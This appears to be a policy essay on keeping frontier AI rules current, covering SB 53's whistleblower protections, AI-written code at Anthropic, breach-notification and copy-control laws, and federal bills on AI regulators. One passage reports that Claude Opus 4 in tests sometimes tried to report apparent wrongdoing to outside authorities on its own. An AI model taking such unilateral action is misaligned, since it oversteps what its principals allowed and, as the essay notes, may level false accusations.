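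The best-known AI whistleblower case of 2026 does not rely on SB 53's new section. Devin Kim, one of the first members of xAI's post-training team, sued xAI and SpaceX on June 9. Kim alleges that xAI fired him after he repeatedly warned its leaders that its chatbot Grok posed discrimination and public safety risks, according to the Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026). Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) bases its claims on section 1102.5 and other general laws.

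Timing is probably the reason. Kim lost his job in September 2025, days before a planned presentation of his safety findings, according to Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. SB 53 took effect the following January. Even now, the law may not cover a similar engineer, since training a model is not obviously the same as managing its risks.

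No lawsuit under SB 53's own whistleblower section appears to have become public. This is only weak evidence that nobody has used the protections, because reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests and internal reports stay inside the company. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed.

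### Evidence from corporate fraud and company hotlines

Research on corporate fraud suggests that employees are valuable witnesses but that protecting their jobs may not be enough to make them speak. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees made about 17 percent of the detections, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 percent said they were fired, quit under duress or had their duties changed significantly.

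Financial rewards seemed to make a large difference in whether employees exposed fraud. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can often claim part of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds. In other industries they exposed 14 percent. Health care also differs in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. SB 53 offers no reward, and AI employees with valuable stock could lose a lot of money if a warning hurt the company.

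There is also some evidence that internal channels help. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed records from a large provider of company hotlines. A typical difference in hotline use between companies was associated with about 7 percent fewer pending lawsuits and about 20 percent less paid in settlements over the next three years for the companies with more use. The study can't rule out that better-run companies have both busier hotlines and less trouble. Still, its findings are evidence against treating a high number of reports as a sign of a bad company.

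Both studies concern misconduct that investigators or courts could eventually confirm. A warning that a model might cause a disaster is a forecast, and officials may find it much harder to act on. The research supports having protections and reporting channels, but it gives little idea of how many AI dangers they would reveal.

### When AI does more of the work

The one assumption whistleblower rules make about technology is that people see the work. At Anthropic, people now see less of it directly. The company reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Daily code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. At that rate, an engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now be responsible for 4,500 and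 could not read them all with the same care.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

It seems to follow that a dangerous shortcut could have fewer human witnesses, so whistleblower protection could reveal less even if the law stayed the same. This is an inference from one company's figures, which don't measure how many people notice or report problems.

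But an engineer who directs 20 agents may instead see more of a project than one who works on a single component. Agents also leave logs, which can be better evidence than somebody's memory of a meeting. Supervising agents might also bring more engineers within SB 53's definition, since a person whose job is to review what agents do has a stronger claim to be "managing" risk than one who only writes code.

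OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face breach supports both views. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against the company cites OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, days later. Yet employees had witnessed warning signs in May and June. They apparently did not recognize how serious the problem was, and protection from retaliation can't help when nobody recognizes the danger.

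Automation could weaken other process rules in a similar way. A reporting deadline that starts when a company "discovers" an incident is hard to apply if monitoring software flags the event and no person reads the alert. A safety review can become a formality if one model writes the assessment, another checks it, and an employee approves the result without having time to examine either one.

In tests described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model sometimes tried to report apparent wrongdoing to outside authorities. But whistleblower laws protect employees, so a developer that trained a model to stop doing this would not be retaliating in the legal sense. Models also make false accusations, so few people would want officials to rely on their reports alone.

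Legislators could keep more human witnesses by protecting everyone who works on a frontier developer's models, including contractors, and by requiring that serious alerts from monitoring software go to a named employee. If the company ignored an alert, that employee would have something specific to report.

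## Two older laws on data-breach notices and mandatory copy controls

The EU's duties on frontier developers have applied for only 16 months, and the American laws are newer, so it is too early to see how either kind of rule holds up over time. Two older American laws have much longer records. California's breach-notification law, a process rule, has been in force since 2003. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a technical specification, required digital audio recorders to include a copy-control system named in the act.

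### California's breach-notification law

The California Legislature's *SB 1386* (2002) requires businesses and state agencies to notify every California resident whose unencrypted, computerized personal information an unauthorized person has acquired, or probably has. Those residents can change their passwords, watch their accounts or freeze their credit. The duty doesn't depend on where the organization stored the data or how the intruder got in, so it covers a stolen laptop as well as a hacked cloud service.

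No other state had such a law at the time. By the end of 2009, 45 states had one. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) dates the last adoptions to 2018. Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements* counts 54 American jurisdictions with a notification law, including the District of Columbia and several territories.

The definition of personal information has needed much more revision than the duty to notify. According to CSU Bakersfield's *California SB 1386*, the original law covered a person's name combined with one of three kinds of number. A hospital that lost its patients' diagnoses, or a website that lost its users' passwords, might not have had to notify anyone. California has since extended the law repeatedly.

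| In force from | What the law covers |
|---|---|
| 2003 | A name with a Social Security number, a driver's license or state ID number, or a financial account number and its access code |
| 2008 | Medical and health insurance information |
| 2014 | A username or email address with the password or security answer |
| 2016 | Data from automatic license-plate readers |
| 2017 | Encrypted data, if the intruder probably took the key as well |
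| 2020 | Fingerprints and other biometric data, passport numbers and other government identifiers |
| 2022 | Genetic data |

New technology explains only some of these changes. Few people in 2003 unlocked a device with a fingerprint or sent their DNA to a testing company. But hospitals already kept medical records on computers, so legislators could have included those records from the start.

The deadline went unchanged for longer. For 22 years, companies had to notify people "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", a standard that about 30 other states share. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 446 (Hurtado)* (2025) records the bill author's complaint that victims might hear nothing for months or even a year. Since January 1, 2026, companies have had to notify people within 30 days of discovering a breach. The new deadline is still somewhat vague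 because, as Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025) explains, companies can take longer to help the police, establish the scope of the breach or restore their systems.

The bill also set a deadline for telling the attorney general about breaches that affect more than 500 residents. Its first version allowed 15 days from discovery. Industry groups objected that companies often don't know by then how many people a breach has affected. In the signed version, the 15 days start when the company notifies consumers, according to Orrick's *California strengthens its data breach notification requirements* (2025). The attorney general may therefore learn of a large breach 45 days after the company does, even if the company claims no extra time.

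### Did the notices reduce identity theft?

States adopted their laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

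In a manuscript version of the paper, Romanosky and colleagues divided the eight years into half-year periods and estimated how a state's complaints changed once its law took effect, relative to the change in other states over the same period. They also adjusted for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud. They estimated a reduction of 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent. Schneier (2009), in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, reported that an earlier draft, with data up to 2007, had found a reduction of only about 2 percent. The benefit was probably real, but it was modest and hard to measure precisely.

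The comparison would be misleading if states had passed laws because their identity theft was unusually bad. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft passed laws sooner. They also quote Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the first law in California and attributed its passage partly to a spelling error and an unrelated concern with digital signatures.

The manuscript reports that identity theft was about 3 percent lower a year after a law took effect, but that the reductions at six and 18 months were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may have taken precautions for a while and then begun to ignore the notices. The figures only weakly support this, because the estimated reduction at 18 months was still 2.4 percent, not much smaller than at 12 months.

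Kesari later examined nearly twenty years of laws and estimated the effect of individual provisions. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states that had not, choosing the weights so that the average matched the state's complaints before adoption.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
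| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| A fixed time limit | −9.3% |
| Notice when encrypted data is stolen with its key | −11.5% |
| A right for consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| Notice even when the company thinks the risk of harm is low | +4.9% |

If these estimates are roughly right, the amendments to the laws mattered at least as much as the original duty. The largest reduction came from closing a gap in the definition. An unamended law from 2003 would still be workable today, but it would probably protect people less.

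The estimate for time limits is among the least reliable, because the comparison states matched the earlier complaints poorly. All the figures depend on what victims chose to report. The increase in the last row surprised Kesari, who had expected companies to abuse an exemption for low-risk breaches. Some critics argue that people stop paying attention to breach notices when they receive too many. This might explain the result, but his data can't confirm it.

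Researchers disagree about why the laws would work. Supporters expected companies to improve their security for fear of losing customers. But Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, found no decline in revenue at 302 stores of an American retailer in the 20 weeks around its disclosure of a large breach.

But *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports that companies had significantly fewer breaches once notification laws applied to them. They were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. These results and the retailer's could both be true, since a company may want to avoid lawsuits, regulators and the cost of sending notices even if its customers stay. The retailer is also a single case, and shoppers may care less about a breach at a store than at a bank.

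### How the Audio Home Recording Act controlled copying

A copy of an analog cassette sounds worse than the original, and a copy of that copy sounds worse still. Digital audio tape, which reached consumers in the late 1980s, eliminated this loss of quality, and record companies feared that one purchased disc could supply an endless chain of perfect copies. They threatened to sue manufacturers, who held off selling the recorders in the United States. The two industries reached a compromise, which Congress enacted in October 1992.

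The act banned the sale of consumer digital audio recorders that lacked the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. It also required manufacturers to pay a royalty on each recorder and blank disc or tape, and in return it protected consumers from copyright suits over noncommercial home recording.

The system used a few bits of data that traveled with the music from the player to the recorder. They indicated whether the recording was under copyright and whether it was an original or a copy. The recorder checked them and did one of three things:

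- If the music was not marked as copyrighted, it recorded without restriction.
- If the music came from a copyrighted original, it made the recording and marked it as a copy.
- If the music came from a copy of a copyrighted recording, it refused to record digitally.

A person could therefore make any number of tapes from a CD, but nobody could make another digital copy from those tapes. Without the control, if someone gave copies to ten friends, each of whom made ten more, and so on, the third round would add 1,000 perfect copies. The control would stop the copying after the first ten.

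The act allowed more than one technology. Manufacturers could use a different system with the same functions, or any other system that the Secretary of Commerce certified as preventing unauthorized serial copying. Congress had thus allowed for better copy controls, but not for a change in the machines people used to copy music.

### Computers and the Diamond Rio

The act covered devices whose recording function was designed or marketed primarily for making digital audio copies for private use. An ordinary computer did not qualify, because people bought it for many other purposes. Hard disks also fell outside the definition of a digital musical recording, which covered only objects that contained sounds and little else.

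Leaving out computers made little practical difference in 1992. A minute of CD music takes up about 10 megabytes, so a 100-megabyte hard disk, a common size then, could hold only two or three songs. By the late 1990s, the MP3 format had cut the space a song took up by about nine tenths, and disks had grown to several gigabytes. People began copying their CDs onto computers and exchanging the files online. The MP3 format has bits for marking a file as copyrighted and as an original or a copy, but most software ignored them.

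In 1998, Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a portable player that stored about an hour of music. Owners copied a CD onto a computer and then moved the files to the Rio by cable. The Recording Industry Association of America sued because the Rio lacked copy control and Diamond had paid no royalty. In June 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that the act didn't cover the Rio because it recorded from a hard disk, which didn't count as a digital musical recording.

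The record companies argued that any manufacturer could now escape the act by passing music through a computer. The court accepted that this might be true but thought Congress had deliberately created the loophole. Copy control would have been useless in the Rio anyway, because the player had no digital output to copy from.

Apple's iPod followed in 2001, and Sony stopped making digital audio tape recorders in 2005. In 2020, another federal appeals court held that the act did not cover car stereos that copied CDs onto a built-in hard drive, again because the drive also contained other material. The act still applies to products such as stand-alone CD recorders, but few people buy them.

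This is a better example of technical obsolescence than SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. The act was written for machines that only played and recorded music, and most copying moved to machines with many other uses. But the exemption for computers was also a political choice. If Congress had included them, the act would have covered far more copying, though its controls would still have been weak because a program can ignore or change the copy-control bits. A workable rule for computers would have needed a different technical method and much more government involvement in computer design.

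New technology made the definitions in both laws outdated, but only California kept updating its own. It could add genetic data to a list without changing the rest of the breach law. Extending the recording act to computers would have required renegotiating an agreement between two industries and including the computer industry, which had good reasons to stay out.

### When a planning law stops changing behavior

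A law can remain in force long after it stops changing anyone's behavior. State pollution-planning laws illustrate this better than breach-notice laws do, and they are the closest older equivalent of the safety frameworks that large frontier developers must write. In the 1990s, 14 states required factories that used toxic chemicals to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. These laws did not prescribe an emissions limit or a technology.

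*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) covers just over 31,000 American factories, some under these laws and some not. Those with a planning duty reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) puts the additional reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar factories. Later summaries of Bennear's study usually give this additional reduction as about 30 percent, lasting around six years after a state adopted its law.

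The effect likely faded partly because managers find the cheap improvements, such as fixing leaks or buying a less toxic solvent, in a factory's first few plans. After that, they can keep filing plans without finding much more to change. Participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe doubted that planning alone would persuade companies to make large investments, and warned that some would treat it as a formality. Factories without a planning duty may also have caught up. In that case the law still helped by bringing improvements forward several years.

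Changes in pollution are also hard to measure, because factories had to report their releases of a chemical only if they used more than a certain amount of it. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds and a factory reduces its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900, it no longer has to report, so all its releases of that chemical disappear from the official total, although it is still releasing almost as much. EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (2004), a progress report on research that included Bennear's study, estimates that this effect may account for up to 40 percent of the observed decline in Massachusetts. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* adds that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

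The EPA report also describes a model in which planning duties are likely to be cheaper than conventional rules for the same reduction in risk when four conditions hold: companies differ greatly, the risk is hard to measure, its size is uncertain, and a regulator would need a lot of information to write detailed rules. Frontier AI clearly meets the last three. This supports requiring safety frameworks for now, but it doesn't imply that the frameworks will keep reducing risk after developers have made the easy improvements.

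Researchers will find it hard to measure the effect of California's AI law. The studies of identity theft and pollution had years of data and many states without the relevant law for comparison. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and most are subject to California's law, so no similar group exists to show what they would have done without it.

### A railway standard that has lasted since 1846

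The breach law and the recording act were chosen for their contrast, so they can't prove that process rules generally outlast technical specifications. Some very specific technical standards have lasted a long time. The Gauge Act of 1846 required new passenger railways in Great Britain, with some exceptions, to lay their rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. That is still the normal distance there, although diesel and electric trains have replaced steam.

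In trials before the act, locomotives on the Great Western Railway's wider track performed better. But Britain already had about seven times as much track of this narrower width, and passengers and freight had to change trains wherever the two met. The standard was useful because everyone followed it. A railway company gained nothing by building a train that didn't fit the track, and each new line and locomotive built to the standard made it more useful.

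Copy control had no such support, since listeners wanted to copy music freely and manufacturers could sell more players by letting them. A common file format for AI incident reports might last for the same reason as the railway gauge, because developers and agencies would all benefit from using the same one. A required safeguard that makes a model slower or more expensive gives developers a reason to look for a way around it, so legislators should expect to revise its wording more often.

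## Updating the rules through SB 53's yearly review and the federal bills of 2026

A specification that goes out of date quickly does less harm if someone can replace it just as quickly. Supporters of named tests and compute thresholds can answer much of the criticism by proposing a faster way to amend them, usually through a regulator. How well this works depends on how often the regulator acts, how long each change takes and which parts of the law it may change.

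### How often a test needs replacing

Suppose a law names a test that separates the strongest models from the rest for eight months, about the time ARC-AGI-3 took to go from nearly unsolved to a perfect score. If officials choose a new test every 24 months, the rule has a useful test only a third of the time. If they choose one every six months, they replace each test while it is still useful, so the rule is always current.

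This assumes that each test applies from the day officials choose it. In practice they have to publish a draft, read comments and give companies time to prepare, and models keep improving meanwhile. With a delay, the calculation becomes

share of time current = (useful life − delay) ÷ length of cycle

up to a maximum of 100 percent.

| Revision cycle | No delay | Three-month delay | Six-month delay |
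|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 33% | 21% | 8% |
| 12 months | 67% | 42% | 17% |
| 6 months | 100% | 83% | 33% |

A six-month cycle with a six-month delay is no better than a 24-month cycle with no delay. The figures also depend on a good new test being available whenever officials need one. But a definition that stays useful for five years would always be current, even with the slowest combination in the table, so a law doesn't need the same cycle for everything in it.

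### Who can change the rules now

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to report each year, starting January 1, 2027, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that this report replaced a proposal to let the attorney general change the law's scope by regulation. The department can only advise the legislature. The compute threshold is an obvious place to start, because the first report is due less than a month after Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below it.

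California bills usually take effect the following January (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A faster change requires something like an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. A recommendation made in January 2027 would therefore normally take effect in January 2028 at the earliest. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds during that year, a threshold that was right when the department proposed it would be three times too high when it took effect.

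The review that SB 53 requires also leaves out the definition of a critical safety incident, which failed in the Hugging Face case. The department could presumably mention the definition anyway.

Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on September 18, 2026, worked faster. It gave state agencies 59 days, until November 16, to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting. Newsom announced the results on November 18. But the order directs state agencies, so developers' duties under SB 53 stay the same until the legislature acts.

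The order also directed agencies to speed up two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with approval criteria due by May 2027. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. According to Moses, neither law requires developers to be audited.

The European Commission has more power, because it can amend the AI Act's 10^25 threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The Commission can move the threshold in either direction, and the AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The AI Office can also encourage revisions to the Code of Practice, though a revised code would bind only the companies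 that accept it.

New York's new office can issue rules that add detail to the statute, but an agency's rules can't normally override a statute, so the office probably can't change the 10^26 threshold.

### Three federal bills

Three bills in Congress would give far more of this work to a regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, as of December 4, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

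| Bill | Fixed in the statute | Left to officials in the Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Compute threshold, company size tiers, definition of an incident, framework topics, yearly audits | Minimum standards for frameworks, licensing of private verifiers, increases in the thresholds |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | The evaluation system, with private organizations verifying models |
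| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government testing before internal or outside use, liability for some harms, emergency power to halt a model | Safety standards, limits on the growth of capabilities, required levels of human oversight |

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and the new version contains no binding federal safety standards. The July version, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), included a detailed procedure for updating the rules. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and reviewed them at least once a year.

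The compute threshold would have changed more slowly, with a review every two years and at least 180 days between publishing a change and applying it. The Under Secretary would have had to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" but could only have raised the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, as Anthropic recommends, but lowering it would have taken an act of Congress.

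The July bill dealt with tests more cleverly. It required the largest developers to hire a licensed private verifier, called an independent verification organization (IVO), instead of naming specific tests. To get a license, the verifier had to submit its benchmarks and methods and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary had to revoke the license if the "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete." A verifier that relied on old tests would therefore have lost its business, but only if someone in the department noticed they were outdated.

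The bill would also have let the government act before the rules were updated. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could have restricted a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final one 90, and renewing a final order would have required a new finding of danger.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. A requirement to get approval before release can last a long time because the regulator can change what an applicant must show. But an outdated evaluation would do more damage under such a requirement than under a disclosure law, because it could hold back harmless models and give dangerous ones official approval.

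The SAFE AI Act draft, sponsored by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, delegates the most. Jacobs describes it as "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could require companies to specify and respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". It could also limit what goes into developing a model, which might mean computing power. If one measure of growth stopped working, CAISI could presumably choose another without new legislation.

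But most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the measures would begin in July 2028. A test that stays useful for eight months would be out of date by then, and so would its replacement. The draft avoids this by not specifying such tests in advance, but until July 2028 the government would have little to rely on except its emergency power.

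Congress can draft AI legislation quickly. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, seven weeks passed between the June discussion draft of the *Great American AI Act* and the introduction of its frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act. But none of the three bills has passed, and Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the July version with Trahan, is not formally a sponsor of the revised version.

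Federal law could also stop states from updating their own rules. The June draft had a three-year clause overriding state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The current bills would not override stronger state laws, so California could correct its incident definition without waiting for Congress.

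### Standards revised in cycles

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticized SB 53 as a federal model, has proposed binding standards that a regulator would revise on a fixed cycle. In ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the statute lists five areas of risk that every safety framework must address:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
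- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including misalignment and loss of control

The regulator could add to this list but not remove from it. It would also set the minimum standards and review the 10^26 threshold, which it should eventually replace with a definition based on capability.

Under ARI's plan, new standards could never give the public a smaller margin of safety than the previous ones. This would stop a regulator from relaxing the rules under pressure, but it could be hard to apply when the tests change. If officials replaced a test of chatbot answers with a test of agents, they would have no common scale to show that the new margin was at least as large. Companies that thought the new standard was too strict could sue, as could safety groups that thought it was too weak.

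ARI recognizes that AI could improve too quickly for the cycle to keep up, particularly if it takes over more of the research. Developers would therefore file confidential quarterly reports on how much of their research AI carries out, including the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of AI output that people check. They would report major changes within four business days.

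If a danger couldn't wait for the next cycle, senior officials could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date gives legislators a reason to reconsider old rules, but it would also end useful ones if Congress were deadlocked.

### A waiting period of 60 to 90 days

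In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposes slowing development to give evaluators time to work. He suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He also proposes outside testing and government power to block risky training.

A 90-day wait doesn't become obsolete the way a benchmark does, but its effect depends on how fast companies develop models. If a developer normally takes 12 months to produce a much stronger model, the wait extends that to about 15 months. If AI shortens the work to three months, the same wait doubles it to six. The wait would thus slow development proportionally more as development sped up, which is useful if the main fear is that AI research will accelerate out of control. These are maximum effects, because staff and older models can keep working during the wait.

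A fixed 90-day wait is less suitable as a guarantee of careful testing. Evaluators would get the same 90 days for a modest improvement as for a completely changed model, and they might need longer even now. METR published its November review of Anthropic's models 113 days after the date the review covered, though Anthropic spent part of that time on its own report. If models became harder to evaluate, the wait could end before anyone understood the new model. A legislature could extend the wait until the evaluation is complete, but then companies would not know in advance how long it would last.

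The trigger could also go out of date. Someone has to decide what counts as "much stronger", which raises the same problems with benchmarks and perplexity. A developer could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none large enough to trigger it. Measuring the total improvement since the last wait would prevent this, but the regulator would still need a measure that worked.

### Objections to leaving the details to a regulator

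Regulators may lack the expertise to update technical rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a federal blueprint whose assessment requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so the agency would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute also notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

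Supporters of private verifiers reply that the government can't hire people to run the right tests, because those tests don't exist yet. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* gives this as the reason to license verifiers and have them develop the science. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom also argues against trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place".

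Competition between verifiers might produce better tests, but private verifiers lack the same science that CAISI lacks. If developers choose who examines them, a lenient verifier may attract more customers than a good one. ARI's plan is more cautious. Government examiners would do all the work at first, and private verifiers would join only after officials certified that enough qualified ones existed. Developers would pay their fees through a fund run by the regulator, and in the final phase the government would assign one of each developer's two verifiers.

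Another fear is that developers will write the rules, since they know the most about their models. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that developers inform the standards but that government has the final say. Keeping developers and government apart will be difficult in such a small field. One member of the writing group for the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues now works at Anthropic, and another now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53's incident reports. A member of the report's advisory group now works at OpenAI. None of this suggests wrongdoing, but it shows how few people a regulator has to choose from and why ARI wants to restrict moves between examiners and developers.

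Companies can also challenge a regulator's decisions in court. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, federal courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, so a regulator that stretched a vague power to cover a new kind of model would run a considerable risk of losing. After the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, four members of Congress from both parties asked for its legal authority and criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

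Congress can reduce that risk by stating the power explicitly, as the SAFE AI Act draft does for limits on capability growth. The July FRONTIER Act also offered developers a hearing at which the Commerce Secretary had to justify an emergency order, and then review in federal court. Clear authority would not prevent every lawsuit, and a judge might suspend a new rule while deciding the case. If the suspension lasted six months, a test useful for eight months would have only two left when it took effect.

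Frequent changes also make it harder for companies to plan. The Trump administration has shown how uncertain oversight can become without a fixed procedure. In August, five Democratic senators questioned its "unpredictable oversight" and "opaque standards" for judging whether a model threatens national security (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). Their complaint is a reason to give the regulator published criteria and a regular schedule, but Congress doesn't need to write the tests into law to address it.

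Longer notice before a rule changes gives companies more certainty but keeps the outdated rule in force longer. Regulators could give six months' notice before changing which companies the law covers, since a newly covered developer may have to hire staff and write a safety framework. A developer that already runs evaluations could probably switch to a new test within weeks.
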